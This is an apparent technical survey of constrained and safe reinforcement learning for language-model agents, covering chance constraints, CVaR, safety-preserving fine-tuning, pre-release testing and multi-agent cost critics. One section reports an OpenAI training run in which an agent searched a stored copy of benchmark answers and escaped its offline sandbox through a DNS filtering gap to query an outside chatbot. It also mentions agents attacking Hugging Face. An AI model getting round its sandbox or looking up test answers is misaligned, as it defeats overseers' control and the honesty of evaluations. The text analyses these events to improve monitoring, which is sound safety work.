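A policy or critic that has learned about danger on some tasks must also handle new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to imitate GPT-5.2 as it managed customer records in a simulated browser, in one version with safety instructions, such as to warn the user about an invalid email address, and in the other without any.

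On the training tasks, the imitation error was similar with the safe teacher (16.5) and the unsafe one (15.8). On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one. A neural network that learned to fly a simulated drone showed the same pattern. Its error rose from 0.6 to 145 when the teacher avoided dangerous areas and from 0.3 to 25 when the teacher ignored them.

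Slutzky and colleagues argue that the cause lies partly in safety itself, because small changes in a task can require large changes in safe behaviour. They study a simple control problem, in which a controller must also withstand disturbances in the safe version. A mapping's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For the mapping from a task to its best controller, they prove that, under certain conditions, the constant in the safe version is at least

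α³ / ( a (2 + 4b²r) )

times the constant in the ordinary version. Here a measures how much of the system's state carries over to the next step, b the strength of the controls and r the inverse of the penalty on using them. α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how these effects line up.

If α, b and r are all 1, the factor is 1/(6a). With a = 0.1, the safe mapping's constant is at least 1.7 times as large. With a = 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe mapping is harder to learn. The theorem doesn't apply once a exceeds about 0.26. But in simulations, the safe mapping had the larger constant even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

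The results concern imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that agents which learn by interacting with an environment may behave differently. An imitation error also isn't necessarily a violation, since a student can differ from a safe teacher and still be safe. But a learned cost has to solve a similar problem. Deleting the build directory is the task when a user asks for old build files to be removed, but it is a violation if the user asked for a backup first and the agent hasn't made one. A judge trained mostly on the first kind of request could easily miss the violation.

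### An agent that reached the internet

A recent failure at OpenAI shows what can go wrong during exploration when the agent is a capable language model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on a training run of 20 September 2026. The agent had to find information about a person who had written a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet.

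When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines, but those requests failed. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information, and searched a stored copy of the test's questions for the answer. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request.

The agent next found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. It could reach an outside chatbot by sending questions through a public domain service. It sent a test question about the capital of France, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for other ways to reach the web.

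Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted DNS requests to an approved list. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. According to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the company was still reviewing internet access during training.

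This was OpenAI's second pause in a few months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company had improved its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the improvements were not enough. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October in offline environments, though this comes from a small news site.

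OpenAI said that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A correct penalty can make an action rarer after later updates, but it can't undo the action it penalises. It also doesn't check each action before it runs, as a safety critic could, and the published accounts don't mention such a critic.

Before the agent sent anything through DNS, its history contained warning signs that such a critic could have used: failed requests to other search engines, a search for the test's answers and a blocked attempt to reach a chatbot. A critic trained on similar attempts to get around restrictions could have predicted that more would follow. After the answer about France arrived, the history also showed that the DNS route worked, so a filter able to block commands could have prevented the other 18 questions.

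The critic could not have predicted that this route was open, because that depended on the network's configuration, which wasn't in the agent's history. OpenAI itself had misjudged the configuration and wrote its safety case on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

What the critic learned would also have depended on how the developers defined the cost. If the cost counted only successful connections, and the network had blocked every earlier attempt, those attempts would have had zero cost and the critic would have learned to rate them as harmless. Assigning a cost to every attempt would have given the critic examples before any connection succeeded, but it would have required a judge that could distinguish an attempt to get around the restrictions from ordinary troubleshooting.

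## Average budgets and rare severe failures

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average over episodes. The workspace budget of 0.05 violations per episode allows 50,000 deletions in a million episodes, even with a perfect safety critic and an accurate judge. The budget also counts every deletion as 1, whether the file is a temporary one that the software can recreate or the only copy of someone's thesis.

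A limit on average cost may be the right guarantee when harms are small and reversible. A company that runs a million episodes and restores most deleted files from backups cares mainly about the total harm. It could also define the cost function to reflect severity, for example by counting the hours of work that each deletion destroys. If those numbers are right, the average still predicts the total harm. But a low average does not help a person who loses a thesis, and developers usually know least about how often the most severe outcomes occur and how much harm they do.

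Constraints at every state, like Li and Azizan's, and limits that hold with probability 1, like InferenceGuard's, would rule out rare severe failures, but only under assumptions that learned components don't meet. Other methods allow some failures and limit their number or severity.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. If Z is the total cost of an episode, it requires

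P(Z ≥ z) ≤ β,

where the developers choose the threshold z and the probability β. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend this form for problems with a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. They leave out discounting because later threats often matter as much as the current one.

If the threshold is a single deletion, a chance constraint is close to an ordinary budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two through the inequality

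P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

An agent within the workspace budget therefore causes a violation in at most 5% of episodes. But an agent can meet that 5% limit and still exceed the budget. If it ran 20 destructive commands in 5% of episodes, it would satisfy a chance constraint with β = 0.05 but average one violation per episode, 20 times the budget.

Wachi and colleagues describe chance constraints as hard to solve directly, so many methods limit the expected number of violations instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is enough to satisfy the chance constraint when there is no discounting. With discounting, the budget must be multiplied by γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the last one. For a 20-turn episode with γ = 0.95, a budget of 0.05 becomes 0.019.

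Either kind of limit still allows 50,000 of a million episodes to go wrong. A chance constraint is more useful when its threshold marks serious harm. For example, developers could require that at most one episode in 100,000 destroys more than ten hours of work.

### Limits on the worst cases

A chance constraint ignores how far an outcome goes past the threshold. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes this into account by averaging the cost over the worst episodes. At confidence level α, it covers the worst 1 − α of them, and Chow and colleagues write it as

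CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The minimum occurs where ν is the value-at-risk, the lowest cost that at least a share α of episodes do not exceed.

Suppose a careless agent destroys one hour of work in 5% of episodes, while a mostly careful agent destroys 50 hours in 0.1% of them.

| | Careless agent | Mostly careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (hours) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
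| Episodes with a loss | 5% | 0.1% |
| Value-at-risk at 99% (hours) | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% (hours) | 1 | 5 |
| CVaR at 99.9% (hours) | 1 | 50 |

An expected-cost budget can't distinguish these agents. A chance constraint on any loss favours the mostly careful one, and CVaR favours the careless one.

CVaR adds little if an episode's cost is always 0 or 1. It then equals the failure probability divided by 1 − α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is the same as setting an ordinary budget on average cost. Developers need a cost that measures the severity of failures before CVaR can add much.

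Constraining CVaR also requires a different critic, one that predicts the distribution of costs. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) explains that an ordinary safety critic is mathematically simple because it predicts only the average cost. The paper cites two earlier methods with critics that predict the distribution, both of which had fewer violations than methods that constrained the average.

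Training on the worst cases also needs a lot of data. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the simplest way to sample the tail is to discard everything outside it. To collect 100 episodes from the worst 0.1%, the workspace agents would have to run 100,000 episodes, which would take a billion tokens.

Researchers have tried this kind of objective on chat models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports controlling sentiment and reducing toxicity better than standard RLHF. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the method maximises the average reward of the worst responses instead of all responses. It has no separate cost or budget.

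Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, add a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) determine which parts of the distribution count. Equal weights correspond to the average, and weights only on the highest costs correspond to CVaR.

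On a 3-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe responses to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for *Safe RLHF*. Its average cost was higher but its CVaR was lower, which is the trade-off a tail constraint is meant to produce. However, the same cost model had guided the training and judged these responses. When a separate judge compared responses to unfamiliar harmful prompts, RAD won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

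A weakness of the formula is that it counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose every response has a cost of 0 before training, and afterward 99% have a cost of −20 and 1% have a cost of +100. With weights for CVaR at 95%, the left-hand side is 16, which satisfies the limit of κ = 10 used in the experiments. But CVaR has risen from 0 to 4. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if no part of the distribution gets worse, a condition they say training usually comes close to meeting.

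### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to fine-tuning that could undo a model's safety training. They use a set of prompts paired with safe answers. For prompt i, the degradation is

Δ_i = ln p_old(safe answer) − ln p_new(safe answer),

which is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. Existing methods typically control the average of Δ_i.

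A low average can include many failures. If the degradation Δ_i is 0.9 for 5 prompts out of 100 and zero for the rest, the average is 0.045. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that when degradation is never negative and averages μ, the share of prompts above a threshold τ can be anything below μ/τ. With an average of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, almost half of the prompts can exceed the threshold. Even more failures can fit within the same average if other prompts improve, because their negative Δ_i offsets the failures, as harmless answers could offset harmful ones in *Safe RLHF*.

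Their constraint therefore requires that at most a share α of prompts degrade by more than τ. This share changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They replace the count with a function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Δ_i exceeds τ. If the average of φ is at most α, so is the share of failures. One choice is the exponential exp(β(Δ_i − τ)), which is smooth. The experiments used a ramp,

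φ = max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0),

with β = 10, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. At these settings, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ_i, 0), and the constraint becomes

average of max(Δ_i, 0) ≤ 0.005.

The method limits an average in which improvements cannot offset failures, and the limit is strict enough to bound the share of failures. This limit can be much stricter than the chance constraint. If one prompt in 200 has a degradation of 1 and the others don't change, the average reaches its limit, although only 0.5% of prompts are above the threshold.

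To stay within the limit, the method corrects each training step. Let L be the loss on the new task and g the average of φ minus α, so that the model is feasible when g ≤ 0. An ordinary step follows −∇L. The corrected direction is

d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / |∇g|²).

This is the direction closest to −∇L that satisfies ∇g · d ≤ −κg, where κ controls how fast updates may use up the remaining slack. Suppose a model has two parameters, the ordinary direction −∇L is (1, 1), and only the second parameter affects safety, with ∇g = (0, 1). At the limit, where g = 0, λ is 1 and the direction becomes (1, 0). If g is −0.5 and κ is 1, the remaining slack allows the direction (1, 0.5).

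This method recalculates λ at every step to prevent violations, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier rises only after one occurs. The model starts feasible by definition, because every Δ_i is zero before fine-tuning. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, it would be guaranteed to stay feasible at every iteration.

This guarantee doesn't hold in actual training, which estimates g and its gradient from 10 safety examples at a time. If 5% of prompts are above the threshold, about 60% of these batches contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a safety buffer to the estimate. The optimizer they list, AdamW, also rescales each parameter's step, so the model may not move in the direction the formula gives.

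### Three models and poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful answers and half from an ordinary task (classifying sentiment, sorting news or solving school mathematics problems). The table shows the percentage of 700 new harmful prompts that received a harmful reply, according to a classifier.

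| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning (sentiment / news / maths) | Constrained fine-tuning (sentiment / news / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 54.6 / 54.5 / 63.7 | 34.0 / 34.0 / 36.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 67.0 / 67.2 / 68.1 | 53.9 / 53.6 / 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 91.0 / 91.5 / 89.4 | 77.6 / 78.5 / 79.4 |

In all nine cases, the constrained model's rate of harm stayed close to its starting level. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the constraint reduced accuracy most in mathematics, where the smallest model reached 26.7% instead of 63.3%. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 17.0%. Two other defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, kept harm equally low for that model but left its accuracy below 14%.

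The method preserves whatever level of safety the model has at the start. The initial training on safe answers had raised the harmful rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%, and that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6%. The constraint measures degradation from the end of that training, so it kept both models near these higher rates.

The results for the most harmful replies were less consistent. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, although the share of harmful replies hardly changed.

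The experiments also don't show whether limiting severe failures works better than limiting the average, because none of the seven rival defences applied the same correction to an ordinary average. A version that enforced the same constraint with a Lagrange multiplier instead allowed more harm in mathematics (38.0% against 30.3%) and news (34.6% against 32.4%), and about the same in sentiment. This gives some support to correcting each step, though doing so roughly doubled the time per step compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

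The method also differs from training an agent. It uses supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, and it measures the probability of one written answer, not the harm in what the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own outputs in future work. For the workspace agents, this would mean running episodes and recording what each command did, but violations would again be too rare to appear in most batches.

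### Testing before release

Developers can also test a finished model and release it only if it passes. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into *Safe RLHF*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the others, with a stricter cost limit than necessary to leave a margin. It then runs the model on the m prompts it set aside and calculates an upper bound on the expected cost,

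U = average cost + t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the chosen confidence, at about 1.28 for 90% and a large sample. If U is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep their previous model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. The model passes with 4,000 test prompts, where U is −0.30, but fails with 100, where U is +0.79.

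The theorem guarantees that, at 90% confidence, the method returns a model with an expected cost above the limit at most 10% of the time. This guarantee requires neither a small update nor an accurate critic, but it doesn't cover intermediate policies. In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 4%. The trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

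The test certifies an average and assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare and severe. A harm that occurs in one response in 10,000 would be missing from a sample of 4,000 about 67% of the time, and neither the sample average nor the standard deviation would then reflect it.

For severe failures, developers can count bad episodes directly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, they need

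0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 episodes without a failure, or 30 million tokens in the workspace, are therefore enough. If one failure occurs, the same claim needs about 4,740 episodes in total, and the developers must have decided in advance to allow one failure. A claim of less than one failure in a million episodes needs about 3 million episodes without a failure.

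Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass the test by completing 2,995 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. Developers may then be tempted to retrain and test again until a version passes. But if every version has a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

The claim also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, just as a trust-region guarantee applies only to the mix of training workspaces. If an agent fails only in database migrations, and these rise from 1% to 20% of tasks, its overall failure rate rises from 0.05% to 1%, ten times the limit. Chittepu and colleagues similarly warn that, for HC-RLHF, harmful prompts may become more common and users may reword requests to avoid detection.

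Developers can still make a weaker claim if they can limit how much the mix of tasks changes from the test. If no kind of task becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, a failure rate below 0.1% stays below 0.5%. This bound does not cover kinds of task that the test never included.

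## Teams of language model agents

MACPO's remaining conditions are that the agents act independently given a shared state, each incur costs only for their own actions, share one reward, and update one at a time. But language model agents read each other's messages, often run on the same weights, and may work alongside a model that the developers can't train.

### Messages, shared weights and untrained members

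Agents can usually exchange messages without violating the independence condition. If the coder and the runner take turns, each turn is a separate step in which one agent acts and the other does nothing. The coder's message is already part of the state when the runner reads it, so the joint policy is still a product of the individual policies. The condition would fail only if the runner could react to a message in the same step that the coder sent it.

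It is harder to provide a state that both agents observe. The runner may see the coder's messages but not its private reasoning or the files it has opened. In the proof, we can still define the state as everything both agents have read and written, and treat the runner's policy as one that ignores part of it. The agents' KL divergences still add up, and each agent can still keep its old policy, so the argument about reward still holds. But the runner can't act differently in two situations that look the same to it, so the team may end up with a worse policy than if both agents saw the full state.

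MACPO changes one agent's policy while the others stay fixed, but if the coder and runner share weights, an update for one also changes the other. Gu and colleagues designed their methods for agents with separate parameters and warn that sharing them can lead to poor solutions. Suppose the tests pass only if exactly one agent changes a setting. If two agents have identical policies and each changes it with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), at most 0.50. Agents with different policies could succeed every time. Telling each copy of a language model its role in the prompt avoids this particular problem, but every update still affects both roles.

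Developers can avoid this problem by treating two roles that share one set of weights as a single policy that takes every turn. They can then drop the multi-agent part of the proof and use the single-agent bound, provided that the KL divergence includes both roles' tokens and the cost includes both roles' violations.

The same approach suits systems that create agents as they work, whereas MACPO assumes a fixed list of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report by Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. If all the sub-agents run on the same weights, creating one is just another action of the shared policy.

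An untrained member, such as a commercial model called over the internet, can count as part of the environment. Its policy doesn't change, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. But the guarantee lapses if the provider replaces the model. Suppose the coder writes a wrong path in 2% of episodes, and the untrained runner catches half of these errors before running the command. The violation rate is then 1%. If a new version of the runner catches only 10% of the errors, the rate rises to 1.8%, although no trained policy has changed. An untrained runner also can't learn from its own cost, so training can't reduce deletions if they count only against the runner.

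Developers choose whether the agents share a reward. Of the 84 papers and systems in Zhang's collection, 10 use a shared reward and 15 a hybrid one. WaltzRL's feedback agent has its own reward, and Self-RedTeam's players have opposite ones. Only the reward half of MACPO's theorem requires a shared reward, because a valid bound on cost would hold whatever the agents were trying to maximise.

### Which critic registers a deletion

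The condition on costs fails most clearly when agents give each other instructions. Suppose the coder's message to the runner contains a wrong path in 2% of episodes. The runner carries out the wrong instruction 90% of the time, causing a deletion with a cost of 1, and otherwise asks for confirmation, which prevents the deletion. If nothing else can go wrong, the expected cost is 0.018 before the message, 0.90 after a message with a wrong path, and 1 once the runner has carried out the instruction.

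| Critic | Cost advantage of the coder's message | Cost advantage of the runner's command |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's own cost | 0 | not calculated |
| Runner's own cost | not calculated | +0.10 |
| Team's cost, on both agents' turns | +0.88 | +0.10 |

In the game that Gu and colleagues define, the coder's critic predicts no cost because the coder deletes nothing. The runner's critic raises its cost estimate to 0.90 as soon as the message arrives. Executing the command then has a cost advantage of +0.10 and asking has one of −0.90, so the runner learns to ask more often. The coder doesn't learn to write the right path, because MACPO uses the runner's estimate only to judge the runner's actions.

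Applying a critic for the team's cost to both agents' turns corrects this. The two advantages then add up to 0.98, which is the actual cost of 1 minus the 0.018 expected at the start.

These numbers don't measure blame. If the runner carried out every instruction without checking it, its command would have an advantage of zero and the coder's message would account for the whole 0.98, even though a check by the runner would have prevented the deletion.

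Zheng and colleagues' method for dividing a team's cost would not solve the problem, because it divides each cost only among the actions taken when the cost arises. The coder isn't acting when the runner deletes the file, so the method would assign the entire cost to the runner. The coder's critic learns from the costs assigned to the coder, so it would again predict zero. The method also trains a critic for the team's average cost, but only to keep the agents' own critics consistent with it.

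Developers could measure a message's effect by going back to the point before it, substituting another message and comparing the outcomes. If the wrong path leads to deletion 90% of the time, ten continuations of each version would almost certainly reveal the difference. But testing all 20 turns of an episode this way would take at least 200 extra continuations. Zhang found few such methods. His collection, which runs to 4 May 2026 and isn't exhaustive, has two entries that assign credit to individual messages, and only one of them, C3, explicitly compares them with alternatives.

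### A team guarantee without a cost

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, come closest to carrying MACPO's sequential updates over to language models. Their method, Sequential Agent Tuning, gives the team one reward and updates the agents in turn. It calculates each agent's advantages for a team in which the agents before it already have their new policies. Agent i's policy may move by at most δ_i nats in any state. According to the theorem, expected reward changes by at least

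Σ L_i − (2γA / (1 − γ)²) Σ √(δ_i / 2) − Σ ζ_i / (1 − γ),

where L_i is the estimated gain from agent i's update, A is the largest advantage and ζ_i is the error in the advantage estimates. A second version also subtracts an allowance for the limited number of samples.

At the usual discount factors, this bound can't provide the monotonic improvement claimed in the paper's title. The limit δ_i also restricts the gain L_i to at most A√(2δ_i) / (1 − γ), the same ceiling that Xie and colleagues prove for the true improvement. The penalty in the middle of the formula is γ / (1 − γ) times that ceiling, so at γ = 0.99 it is 99 times the largest possible gain. For any γ above 0.5, the theorem therefore can't guarantee improvement from an update that uses its full KL allowance, however small that allowance is.

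The TRPO bound avoids this problem. Its margin shrinks in proportion to the KL divergence, while the possible gain shrinks only with its square root, so a small enough step can guarantee an improvement. The same reasoning, applied to one agent at a time, would repair SAT's theorem. At γ = 0.99, though, even the most favourable update would need a KL limit below about 0.00005 nats, and most of the experiments on replacing agents used 0.010. SAT also checks the limit at a high quantile of the sampled states, which leaves out the most extreme ones.

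SAT has no cost function or budget, so it offers no safety guarantee. But it evaluates the joint action of the partly updated team, which MACPO's faulty cost lemma doesn't do. Applying the same calculation to costs, with the repaired margin, would limit how far the coder's update could raise the runner's deletions. Every update would then have to check every agent's cost. With one cost per agent, two agents would need four surrogate costs instead of two, and ten agents would need 100 instead of ten.

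### Replacing a member

SAT also allows developers to replace one agent without retraining the others first. The new agent starts as a blend of the two models,

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_replacement(a | s)^(1/(1+λ)) × π_old(a | s)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where λ rises in each state until the blend is within the KL limit around the old agent. The replacement therefore starts as a near-copy of its predecessor and moves away from it through further training.

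A new policy can stay close to the old one and still be much more dangerous. Suppose the old runner has a probability of 0.0001 per turn of deleting a file outside the workspace, and the replacement is far more likely to do so. A limit of 0.010 nats allows the blend to delete such a file with a probability of up to about 0.0038 per turn. Over 20 turns, expected violations rise from 0.002 to about 0.075, which is over the budget of 0.05. SAT averages the KL divergence over the new policy's actions, which limits increases in rare actions more strictly than averaging over the old policy's actions would.

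The blend is also hard to calculate for text. If an action is a whole turn, converting the product into probabilities requires summing over every possible turn, and if it is a single token, both models need the same vocabulary.

Xie and colleagues started with three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and measured the team's average score on two mathematics contests and a task that involves asking useful questions. Replacing two of the models with 8-billion-parameter versions raised the score from 56.5 to 66.9, while training the larger team from scratch gave 66.5. But replacing one agent with Llama-3.1-8B, also a larger model, lowered the score to 55.9. After replacements, the first stage of training violated the guarantee of monotonic improvement at a rate of 2.5% to 4.7%.

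The main performance claim is uncertain because the paper reports conflicting scores. According to the abstract, a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen models beats Qwen3-32B, a much larger single model, on the two contests. The results table gives this team 86.3% and 76.7%, but the text attributes those scores to a team of three Llama models and gives the Qwen team 70.3% and 63.4%. The starting score of 56.5 in the replacement tests matches the lower figures. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% and 72.9%, so it beat the Qwen team if the lower figures are right.

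### Critics and sampled returns

Enforcing a cost constraint also requires good advantage estimates. Two papers from the same research group compare ways of estimating advantages for reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced MAGRPO, a team version of GRPO, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. MAGRPO samples a group of joint outputs and uses the team's return minus the group's average as every agent's advantage. They avoided a centralised critic because they thought it would scale poorly to the enormous number of possible texts. MAGRPO has neither clipping nor a KL penalty, so the trust-region guarantees don't apply to it.

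In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested critics on teams of two small language models. CoLLM-CC trains one centralised critic on both agents' histories, while CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that uses only its own history. The table shows scores out of 100. For the Minecraft tasks, the score measures how well the finished structure overlaps with the target.

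| Task | Sampled returns (MAGRPO) | Separate critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Writing programs | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building letters in Minecraft | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house in Minecraft | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

Critics made little difference in the writing tasks, which were short and gave frequent feedback. In programming, sampled returns did almost as well as the centralised critic but needed about 5,000 training steps instead of 2,000. The centralised critic helped most in the four-turn lettering task.

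Sampling becomes expensive in long episodes. If training tries K alternatives at every turn, n agents need

nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

model calls for an episode of H turns. Two agents with two alternatives each time need 60 calls for four turns, but more than 4 million for 20 turns. Sampling whole episodes without branching takes far fewer calls, but the estimates are noisier.

Separate critics did worst in the longer tasks and in programming. Each had to predict the team's reward from one agent's history while the other agent's behaviour kept changing. In programming, one wrong token could make a function useless, and the resulting drops in reward made training unstable. MACPO requires a separate cost estimate for each agent, but the critics can all use the same information. These results suggest that each agent's cost critic should receive the whole team's history.

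The comparison involved only rewards, and no task lasted more than four turns. Deletions would also be much rarer than programs that fail their tests, which would make them harder for a centralised critic to learn.

A search of arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no work that trains a team of language models with a cost critic for each agent under a MACPO-type constraint. Among the closest results, *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) trains one model to coordinate several expert models under different budgets. These budgets limit spending rather than harm, as does the method of Si and colleagues.

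*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains teams with a cost critic and a multiplier, but the teams are made up of simulated robots or units in the video game StarCraft. In one StarCraft scenario, the constrained team had two or three fewer casualties than the unconstrained one and won more often. The paper checks its cost predictions only for the robots' speed, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts casualties, which are rare and irreversible.

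### When a rule changes on the way

A correct cost critic for every agent would not keep a team safe if the cost no longer reflected the user's rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of language models lose or alter safety rules as they work, which it calls constraint drift. In one example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one directory becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in an agent's memory. The paper describes four other kinds of drift: an agent delegates more authority than it was meant to have, private information leaks through a message or tool call, a log doesn't show why an action was allowed, or training rewards success that comes from weakening a rule.

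Drift can affect the cost, depending on how the developers calculate it. A program that counts deletions outside the workspace gives the same count whatever the coder tells the runner. But suppose the user asks the coder to keep last month's results, which are inside the workspace, and the coder tells the runner only to clear out old files. A judge that reads just the runner's conversation will find no violation when the runner deletes the results, so the cost will be zero and no critic can learn from the mistake. To prevent this, the judge needs the user's original instruction.

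Li, Ma and colleagues propose Constraint State Governance, which stores the rules outside the conversation. Each rule becomes a signed record with a scope, a priority, an expiry time and a test that software can run. Before any critical action, the software checks that the agent is using the current rules, that it has the authority to take the action and that the action passes every test. The software blocks the action if any check fails, and it logs each decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

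This is a run-time filter, and its guarantee has similar limits. It guarantees that every critical action taken has passed the recorded tests, assuming those tests correctly assess the action's effects. For example, before the runner executes a clean-up script, the software must determine which files the script will delete.

They also propose a training method that compares episodes for usefulness only if they are admissible, meaning that they kept to the rules. An episode with usefulness U gets the advantage

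A = (U − μ) / σ if it is admissible, and A = −λ × shortfall if it isn't,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation among admissible episodes, and the shortfall measures how far the episode was from meeting the rules. The intention is that usefulness can never make up for a violation.

The formula doesn't ensure this. With λ = 1, an episode with a shortfall of 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.1, while a safe episode one standard deviation below average in usefulness gets −1. The update therefore discourages the safe episode more. A larger λ would correct this case, but developers would then have another penalty weight to tune.

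To test the filter, Li, Ma and colleagues replayed 4,979 records from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in teams of language models. Without any defence, private information appeared in the final output in 27.2% of the records and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering only the output reduced leaks there to 2.9% but left leaks through messages unchanged. When the filter also checked messages and shared memory, leaks through messages fell to 3.3%, and the share of records with any leak fell from 68.9% to 5.7%. A cost function based only on final answers would therefore have missed most of the leaks.

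In a replay, however, the agents don't have to continue their work with parts of the messages removed, and they can't look for ways around the filter. The study also used the records to search for the best filter setting for removing private information, without training a language model. The selected setting kept all the permitted information in the final output, and 98.3% of held-out records stayed within the limit on forbidden information.

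Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test delegation or how training affects a team's rules. The replay measured whether messages leaked private information, so their evidence supports checking messages as well as final answers. It doesn't show how often a team loses or alters a rule as agents pass it on.
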